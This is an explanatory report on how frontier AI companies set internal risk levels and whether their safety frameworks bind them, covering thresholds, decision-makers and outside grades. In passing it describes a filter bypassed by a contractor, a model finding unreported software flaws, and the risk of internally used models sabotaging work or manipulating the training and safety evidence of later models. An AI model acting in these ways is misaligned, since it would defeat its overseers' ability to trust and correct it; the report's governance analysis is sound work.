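# Internal risk levels at frontier AI companies: who sets them and whether they bind

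## What is an internal risk level, and what would make it binding?

An internal risk level is the rating an AI company gives one of its models for one kind of severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Company staff test the model, compare the results with a written description of dangerous abilities, and assign a level, which should determine what protections the model needs. The practice began in 2023 among developers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. These companies wrote the rules, grade their own models under them and can amend them, so it is an open question how far a rating constrains the company that assigns it.

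### One release, decided two ways

Suppose a company has finished training a model and plans to release it in nine days. Its biologists have run a trial in which volunteers with undergraduate science degrees worked through a harmless stand-in for weapons work. Those with the model's help got noticeably further than those with only a search engine. The company's filter blocks most requests for this kind of help, but one contractor got around it in an afternoon.

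In one possible outcome, a product manager reads the biologists' report alongside the sales forecast and the news that a competitor will launch next week. The trial was small, and the filter team expects to have a better version within a month. The manager launches on time with the current filter. That may be the right decision, but nobody could have predicted it from the test results, and the same manager might have decided differently on the same evidence if the launch date had been later.

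In the other version, the company published a rule a year earlier. The rule rates a model "High" if it significantly helps people with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, and it bars the release of any High model to customers until the model's filter has survived a month of attacks by outside testers. A named safety officer, whose bonus does not depend on the launch, reads the same report and decides that the model fits the description, so the launch waits. The product manager can dispute the size of the trial but not what follows from the rating. To release the model anyway, the chief executive must sign a statement of reasons, which the company then publishes.

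The second version still requires judgement, since the officer has to decide whether what the biologists saw counts as "significant help". But she has one question to answer, and the launch date is irrelevant to it. Real companies work somewhere between the two versions.

### The vocabulary

OpenAI's real rule resembles the invented one. It uses two risk levels, High and Critical. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reproduces their definitions. High covers abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers abilities that open a new kind of route, with no ready precedent. A capability threshold is the described ability that moves a model up a level. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI's High threshold is meaningful help to a "novice" (anyone with a basic relevant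 technical background) in creating a known threat.

A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, pairs a threshold much like OpenAI's with a set of safeguards that Anthropic calls its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous exchanges), controls on which trusted users may bypass the classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security measures for the company's systems. A framework is a company's published document on how it rates severe risks and what each rating requires. Anthropic's framework is the RSP, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.

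Most frameworks have an "if-then" structure, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls it. Staff first ask whether the model has a dangerous ability. If it does, they ask whether the risk that remains after safeguards is low enough to release the model or train it further. The second judgment depends on estimates of how well the safeguards will work and how well society could absorb a failure. A company that rates its models' abilities carefully can therefore still be lenient about which safeguards it accepts as sufficient.

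Companies report the results in a system card, a document they publish with a model. METR cites, for example, Anthropic's February 2025 card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For biological risk, Anthropic tested how much the model helped novices, how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered a public set of laboratory questions.

Internal deployment means use of a model by the company's own staff or systems, whether or not the company ever releases it. For example, a model that helps write the training code for its successor is internally deployed. Anthropic has a threshold for models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. It expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where such a model could manipulate the training of later models or the evidence about their safety. A rule that takes effect only at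 release does not address that risk. OpenAI's Critical level, however, requires safeguards during development, regardless of the plans for the model.

### Where the frameworks came from

METR put forward the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its RSP, that September. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version defined levels of capability and the protections each required. Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The UK government was then preparing an international AI safety summit for 1 and 2 November and, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, encouraged companies to publish their safety policies beforehand.

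OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its first Preparedness Framework, which had four levels, from low to critical. Under its central rule, as quoted in METR's March 2025 edition of *Common Elements*, the company could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. That score rated the model and its safeguards together. Since a revision in April 2025, OpenAI has rated a model's abilities and then assessed separately whether the safeguards are sufficient.

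At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The commitments were voluntary, but the text, reproduced in AGORA's library of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is more specific than such declarations usually are. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it had chosen them. Each also agreed to set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy the model at all. The companies agreed to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" for keeping these commitments. According to a note in the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.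 The companies had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish their frameworks.

Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, by METR's count: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least twelve and noted that the number had more than doubled that year. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve documents, conditions for halting a deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. A company can therefore have a framework without risk levels in the sense used here.

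### Five tests of bindingness

In this report, a rule is binding if it fixes in advance who decides and what happens next, and if nobody can set it aside without record or consequence. Five questions help apply this definition, though no company or regulator has adopted them as a standard.

1. *Was the criterion written before the decision?* Staff who already know a model's results can draw a criterion around them. A criterion that the company published earlier gives outsiders something to compare with the decision.

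2. *Is the decider named?* A rule that "the company" will assess a risk leaves open whose assessment counts when two departments disagree. The naming can be of an office or a committee, provided that everyone knows which one has the last word.

3. *Is the decider independent of those who want to ship?* A named decider who answers for revenue is in much the same position as the product manager in the first story. Independence can come from a separate reporting line, from a board, or from someone outside the company.

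4. *Does the level fix what must follow?* OpenAI's 2023 rule did this: a model above "medium" stayed unreleased. A rating that leads only to further discussion is information for the people who decide, and they may do what they like with it.

5. *Is a departure recorded, and does it cost anything?* The cost can be a fine, a lost contract, a public embarrassment or a resignation. If a company can ignore its rule without anyone learning of it, the first four answers matter much less.

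These are matters of degree, and a framework can do well on one and badly on another. METR singles out the framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as one of two that rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, while most companies prefer descriptions in words. But the framework received a D in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks. The index found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a deployment decision, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

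The tests measure whether a rule constrains the company, but a rule that does so can still be a poor one. A company that named an independent decider and published every exception, but set its threshold far too high, would pass all five tests and could still release a dangerous model.

### Documented rules that do not bind

The Seoul commitments show how far a written promise can fall short of a binding one. They had a public text, named signatories and a deadline, but no penalty for missing it. They did make it possible for METR to draw up its list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which recorded six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. In July 2026, well over a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish one.

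The same gap appears in the newer "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House in September 2026. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies agreed to internal controls on their models, independent audits, and a board-level committee to review reports on those controls. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a means of enforcing it. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have since set dates: outside auditors by 31 December, then control standards and board reviews in January. These dates will make it easier to see if the companies break their promises. On the five tests, the accord makes some progress on independence and on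 the record of departures, but any penalty for breaking it would have to come from public reaction.

Some companies say openly how binding their commitments are. The current RSP requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and says it will grade its own progress against them. If it misses a goal, it records the miss but does not have to stop anything as a result.

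Publishing a framework puts pressure on a company only if somebody checks whether the company follows it. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a May 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that people paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks said or whether companies followed them. Attention has grown since, and several governments now attach legal duties to the frameworks. But in 2026 the index's reviewers concluded that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide. Anthropic's framework received the best grade, a B-minus.

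### What strict rules cost

A framework should not necessarily score as high as possible on all five tests, mainly because nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well. An engineer who assesses a nuclear plant can use records of how often pumps and valves fail. The Frontier Model Forum points out that AI developers have no such history, so their estimates are mostly qualitative, and the numbers they do give often come from asking experts. METR noted in March 2025 that there was also no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable" level of risk.

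A strict rule built on a weak test can block harmless models or let dangerous ones through. Suppose a company holds back any model that scores above 70 per cent on a particular set of biology questions. If the questions are easier than real laboratory work, the rule will block harmless models, along with abilities useful for drug discovery, because the same knowledge can be used for both harm and medicine. If the questions miss the practical skills that matter, a dangerous model will pass, and the company can truthfully report that it followed its rule. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its present approach, which asks for a strong argument that the model is safe. It says that it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough.

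Lawmakers face the same difficulty. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's frontier AI law, calls it an "evidence dilemma": acting too early risks entrenching ineffective policies, and waiting could leave society exposed to serious harm.

Competition is another argument against strict limits. A company that stops at a fixed limit while its rivals continue may lose its influence over the field without making anyone safer. Anthropic gave this reason in 2026 for no longer promising to meet its strictest standards alone. The alternative is to judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what other companies' models already pose. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would benefit from this looser standard, acknowledges that it can produce "risk creep", in which each company adds a little to a total that nobody has approved.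 The competitive argument is plausible, but it also suits any company that wants to release its model, which is a good reason to have someone else judge when it applies.

Neither argument applies with equal force to all five tests. Uncertainty about measurement is a reason to keep the criterion general and the response to it flexible, but not to leave the decider unnamed or a departure unrecorded. If anything, it makes the decider's independence more important, because a vague threshold leaves more of the outcome to whoever applies it. Anthropic concedes part of this. It warns that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and concludes that third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate.

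## How exact are the written criteria?

A company can publish a criterion long before it needs it and still decide very little in advance. Most thresholds at the leading companies describe what someone could do with the model's help. Staff must then judge whether the test results match that description, and looser wording leaves them more to decide. If the company has stated only the aim of the required safeguards, it must also decide how much protection is enough while a finished model waits for release.

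### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three fields, all concerning "severe harm". By OpenAI's definition, such harm kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat with no human involved |
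| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

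The time limit for self-improvement is the only criterion staff could check against a calendar. OpenAI's example is an advance as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, made in four weeks. Someone still has to decide which models are a full generation apart. The other criteria depend on words such as "meaningful", "reasonably" and "many".

Before rating a model, OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores it has chosen beforehand as signs that the model may have reached a level. A high score alone does not decide the rating, because OpenAI also applies "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, can ask for slower and deeper work, such as laboratory studies, before it recommends a rating. The threshold table omits the indicative scores, so readers cannot tell from it which test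 results would meet them.

For example, in August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for cybersecurity for Astra, a model it was preparing for release. On 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a replacement test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried the model on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and it assembled working attacks on both.

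This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it does not match the criterion word for word. The criterion refers to "many" critical systems, while the expert results that OpenAI described concern one browser and one operating system. The criterion also requires that the model work "without human intervention", which OpenAI paraphrased in September as working without a person guiding each step. An assessor who read the criterion literally could have kept Astra at High, but OpenAI chose a more cautious reading that the wording also supports.

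OpenAI describes most of its safeguards by their aim. A model rated High needs protections that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. The framework has an appendix of examples, but OpenAI warns readers not to treat it as a checklist. For each deployment, staff list the ways harm could occur, choose a safeguard for each, and set a figure for how well it must perform. Those figures could be demanding, but OpenAI chooses them when it already has a model to release.

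When OpenAI wrote the framework, it had specified no safeguards for Critical models, and it promised to halt further development until it had. This is the most definite consequence in the document, although OpenAI can end the halt by writing the missing standard. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published while Astra's rating was still uncertain, OpenAI said that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and would revise the framework. By late September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was working on a framework for structured, evidence-based safety arguments, which it called an "aspirational north star".

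### Anthropic's table of thresholds

The four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy cover help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Some of the most exact wording is in the footnotes. For new weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model could stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists (perhaps hundreds, according to a footnote). It assumes the users are a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. Their weapon must be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and the baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

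From these details, an assessor knows whom to imagine and what to compare the model with. Staff still cannot test the question directly, since nobody can ethically run a trial in which a well-funded team tries to build such a weapon. They have to infer the answer from safer tasks.

The misalignment threshold is less exact. It requires that the systems be heavily used, have access to sensitive assets, and have a "moderate capacity" for independent action and subterfuge, so that it is "plausible" they could commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences. None of these conditions is tied to a score. The threshold is at least low, because a reviewer needs to show only that the danger is plausible.

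For safeguards, the table has one column for what Anthropic plans to do itself and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plan for known weapons is fairly specific, since the classifiers must be at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic built for the purpose, and a tester could attack both and compare the results. The standard in the industry column is a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For new weapons, Anthropic adds that meeting this standard would probably require security close to SL4, a level defined by the research organisation RAND, but it does not promise to reach that level alone.

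The plan for automated research mixes testable and untestable items. Anthropic's own staff should become better at finding jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards) than all the outside participants in its established reward programmes combined. This can be tested by comparing the two groups' results. The company also plans ambitious "moonshot" research on security, but it could pursue this for years without anyone being able to say whether it had done enough.

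### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In September 2025 it made the definitions more precise, to identify the threats that need the strictest governance and safeguards, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some fields. The company first runs tests it calls early-warning evaluations. Staff then use their judgement to make a "holistic" assessment and decide explicitly whether the risk is acceptable.

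Google DeepMind applies some safeguards as part of ordinary development, before a model reaches a critical level. Exactly when a model crosses that level therefore matters less than it would under a strict if-then rule. But outsiders will find it harder to tell which protections the company added because of a rating and which it would have added anyway.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute index credited Meta with a fuller account of how it identifies risks and models threats, but asked it to make its thresholds measurable and arrange them in tiers. xAI's thresholds are measurable, but breaching one has no fixed consequence. The reviewers also found no test results from xAI on its models' ability to do AI research, which OpenAI and Anthropic both treat as a separate danger.

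### What would a doubled rate of progress look like?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to a formula. The company will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. The second test requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI help, and twice the fastest rate it has recorded without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

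Doubling here means achieving in one year what would otherwise take two. Suppose a company's training compute normally triples each year, and better methods make each unit of compute three times as effective. Together they give a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years give 9 × 9, so a company that has doubled its rate of progress achieves about 81× in a single year. Doubling the ninefold figure to 18× would fall far short, because these gains multiply. The general formula is:

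speed-up = ln(growth this year) ÷ ln(baseline growth)

With growth of 81× against a baseline of 9×, the result is exactly 2.

Compute is easier to measure than efficiency because a company can log how much each training run uses. To estimate efficiency, researchers have to work out how much compute an older method would have needed to match the newer model, and the answer varies with the tasks they choose. Suppose two honest assessors agree that this year's effective scaleup was 60× and that compute used to triple each year. One thinks efficiency also used to triple each year, which makes the baseline 9× and the speed-up 1.86. The other thinks efficiency used to grow 2.5× a year, which makes the baseline 7.5× and the speed-up 2.03. Only the second assessor would conclude that the threshold has been met.

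They could also disagree about the cause. A company would reach 81× if compute and efficiency each grew ninefold, but also if compute grew 27-fold and efficiency tripled as usual. In the second case, the company may just have bought more chips, and Anthropic's condition about automation would probably not be met. Real cases will be less clear, because a company can add compute, hire people and hand work to AI in the same year.

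The baseline is the hardest input to establish because it describes a world without significant AI help. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article on Anthropic's filings, Zinner (2026) reports that Anthropic was fairly confident in August that the faster progress of 2025 had causes other than AI. On that view, 2025 belongs in the baseline, and Anthropic would have to double an already fast pace. An assessor who attributes more of the 2025 speedup to AI would use an earlier, slower period as the baseline and find a doubling sooner.

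METR, an outside assessor working with non-public data, tried to apply the threshold in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version and thought that the public wording understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

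The evidence is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's wider estimate that progress is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for more than half of the acceleration. AP (2026) described Anthropic as developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the policy uses a different comparison. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the project and had read only the public version, concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

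Anthropic changed its position within eight days. Zinner quotes the prospectus that the company filed with US regulators before selling shares to the public. In the version of 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. In the next day's version of the prospectus, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The last two statements are compatible because the threshold can depend on the pace of progress across models, including models that do not yet exist.

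The outcome therefore depended on the words "or expect". They let Anthropic act before the evidence was complete, which is sensible for a danger that may show up in benchmarks only after the research behind it has finished. But they also make the decision depend on forecasts that outsiders cannot examine. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

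### How outsiders grade the wording

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. It used 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

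These percentages compare the companies with an ideal that the researchers took from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers built on an earlier proposal by Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote this study, so a different group might have drawn up a different ideal. They gave credit for having a commitment but did not judge its quality or check whether the company kept it, so the low totals do not show that the companies' practice is equally poor.

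Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it would accept. Companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them. Most qualified serious steps, like pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

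A company that combined the best existing practices could have scored 75 per cent on governance but only 39 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risks are still being developed. Companies may therefore have some excuse for vague thresholds, but not for failing to say who makes the decisions.

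Several of the scored texts are now out of date. Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2 when the study appeared. The company replaced it with version 3.0 in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. Google DeepMind amended its framework in April, and Meta and xAI have also published fuller or updated documents. OpenAI still applied its April 2025 text to Astra.

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers more than the wording of frameworks. It has 37 indicators in six domains and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute collected public documents and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five of the nine answered. The seven reviewers then graded each domain, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

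| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The framework grades reflect more than the companies' own documents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no framework, and their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. Among companies with detailed texts, the reviewers repeatedly asked for measurable thresholds. They wanted Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and OpenAI to write thresholds that outsiders could enforce. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

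The graders have expertise in the questions they grade, and some have taken public positions on them. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute also campaigns, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, a call to prohibit developing AI far beyond human ability. The indicator is in the information-sharing domain, so it can affect a company's overall grade but not its grade for safety frameworks.

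Anthropic came first in both exercises, but the two are not fully independent, because the index's four indicators for safety frameworks have the same headings as SaferAI's four dimensions.

### Numbers or descriptions?

The main practical argument for describing thresholds in words is that tests quickly become obsolete, while a description such as "can replace our research staff" remains usable. Once Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, the test could not distinguish it from a stronger model, and OpenAI no longer fully trusted the score. The company would have had to rewrite a rule tied to that benchmark just when it had the strongest interest in a favourable version. Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research have also reached their ceiling, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report of that month.

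A numerical threshold can also imply more certainty about a model's ability than anyone has. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on that ability, because users may later find better ways to draw it out. For example, a model that scored 65 per cent in March, below a threshold of 70, might score 80 in June with better tools and no further training.

Critics reply that a company cannot fail a criterion that is vague enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, argues that OpenAI's standard for safeguards, "sufficiently minimizing" a risk, sounds right at any level of danger and so does not specify what a High model needs. Stelling and colleagues similarly worry that if a company never states how much risk it accepts, it can later accept more without changing its written policy.

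The reply is right about OpenAI's phrase but too strong as a general claim. A company can fail a standard that requires a convincing argument, provided that a competent reviewer reads the argument and may publish a verdict. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the argument did not adequately support that conclusion. Such a verdict is less definite than a missed score and easier for a company to dispute, but METR was still able to reach one under Anthropic's qualitative standard.

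Companies could use test scores to trigger an inquiry and written descriptions of the risk to decide its outcome. OpenAI's indicative thresholds already work roughly this way inside the company, and Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that require less demanding safeguards. If a company published such scores before testing a model, it could still conclude that a high result was misleading or replace a test that had become too easy, but it would have to explain why to readers who knew what the score was supposed to mean.

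## Who sets the risk level, and who can overrule it?

Since the thresholds leave so much to judgement, a model's rating depends heavily on who applies them. Usually, specialists test the model and write up the results, an officer or committee reviews them, and an executive decides what the company will do. Directors may learn of the decision in advance, afterwards or only if they ask. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision on an ordinary release, though at Anthropic a second person must agree.

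### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic makes its main risk decisions through Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months and which assess its models together. Under Anthropic's policy, its own specialists assess the risks and draft the report. They ask colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and they usually also consult trusted outsiders. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead.

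After approving the report, they must promptly send it to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), together with their decisions and the staff's comments. Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 so that people with no financial stake in the company would eventually choose a majority of its directors. The directors can therefore see an objection that the chief executive dismissed, but only after the decision, and the policy gives them no specific power to reverse it. They would have to use the ordinary powers of a board, such as instructing or replacing the chief executive.

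The policy has no procedure for resolving disagreements between the chief executive and the RSO. Since both must approve a decision, either can presumably block it. But the policy does not specify who can appoint or remove the RSO, so one who refused to approve a decision might soon be replaced.

The procedure changes if an argument about marginal risk plays "a major role" in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. The board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the report. Suppose Anthropic concluded that its next model could help a well-funded team make a new biological weapon, and that its safeguards were too weak to keep the risk low. Suppose a competitor had already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The chief executive and the RSO might argue that one more such model would add little risk, but they could not go ahead on that basis without approval from the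 board and the trust.

It is unclear exactly when this requirement applies. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and relies only "partly" on marginal risk, it must explain the comparison with its competitors in the report, but it does not need the extra approvals. When a partial role becomes a major one is a question of interpretation, which the policy leaves to the RSO. The RSO is also one of the two people who can approve the report without the board when the extra approvals are not required.

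### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic lists six duties for the RSO. The officer is responsible for interpreting the policy, proposing changes to it, approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, and checking that major contracts are consistent with it. The officer is also responsible for overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources, and for handling reports of possible violations.

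The same person therefore helps write the rules, applies them and decides what they mean. This saves time, and an officer who knows why Anthropic adopted a clause may apply it more intelligently than a newcomer would. But no other official below the board has a formal role in correcting a lenient interpretation. The policy's one provision for this problem is that at least one board member must be able to receive staff reports about the RSO's own conduct.

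The policy does not name the RSO. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took over the post from Sam McCandlish in October 2024. Both are co-founders, whom a chief executive cannot easily ignore, so the office has more weight than its written powers suggest. But a co-founder also owns shares in the company, so even an RSO with no sales targets gains if the company's products succeed.

### Decisions between Risk Reports

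Anthropic releases models more often than it publishes Risk Reports. When a model comes out between reports, the main check in the policy is the RSO's approval. If Anthropic determines that the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it must also publish an analysis of the new model. The policy leaves that determination to "we" and names no official, though the RSO's authority over interpretation presumably covers it.

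Use by Anthropic's own staff follows a looser procedure. The RSO's duty to approve relevant deployment decisions can extend to internal deployment, but the policy does not require a model to pass a separate review before staff start using it. Anthropic has still held such a review. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company spent 24 hours reviewing an early version's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) before giving staff wide access in early 2026, because it wanted assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. A day is a short time to search for rare behaviour, and Anthropic could shorten or skip the review without amending the policy.

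The checks the policy does require come later. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model it has analysed publicly. The 30 days start at that determination, even if staff were already using the model. The next Risk Report must then discuss how the company decided to deploy the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable. Executives may take more care over a decision if they know the company will have to defend it later. But by then, a model used for research could already have helped build its successor.

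### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's procedure is longer and ends with one person's decision. Staff put the results of their automated tests into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The group can either determine whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research. If the model is rated High, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report on the safeguards they have chosen, the evidence that these work, and the remaining risk.

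The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose changes, such as restricting who may use the model. Its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone they designate. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk.

The SAG comes close to setting the rating, since the framework has it "determine" whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it can only recommend what to do next. Leadership could accept the SAG's finding that a model is High, reject its finding that the safeguards are too weak, and release the model. This would not formally break the rule against releasing a High model without sufficient safeguards, because leadership would have judged the safeguards sufficient.

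Leadership can also decide without the SAG. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", so if its members were still waiting for a laboratory study on the eve of a launch, the chief executive could go ahead without their recommendation. Leadership also appoints the members, for one-year terms, and the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. One-year terms let new members bring fresh perspectives, and a company may have to act quickly when it discovers a dangerous flaw. But together these provisions make the group dependent on the people it advises, because a member who regularly recommends delay needs leadership to renew the appointment.

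The SAG has real authority earlier in the process. It approves the threat models, which describe how severe harm might come about, and it makes the final decision when staff are unsure whether the framework covers a model. That second power may matter more than it seems, because a model outside the framework does not need a rating.

OpenAI must document the reports the SAG receives and the SAG's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive material. If leadership rejected a recommendation, some staff could find out. The public might not, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployments but not the SAG's advice.

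### What OpenAI's directors can do

The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions on behalf of the board. It can review them and demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. These explicit powers are stronger than those Anthropic's policy gives its directors. However, while the framework gives the committee "visibility into processes", it does not require leadership to notify the committee when leadership rejects the SAG's advice or acts without it, so the directors may have to ask about such a decision before they can use their powers.

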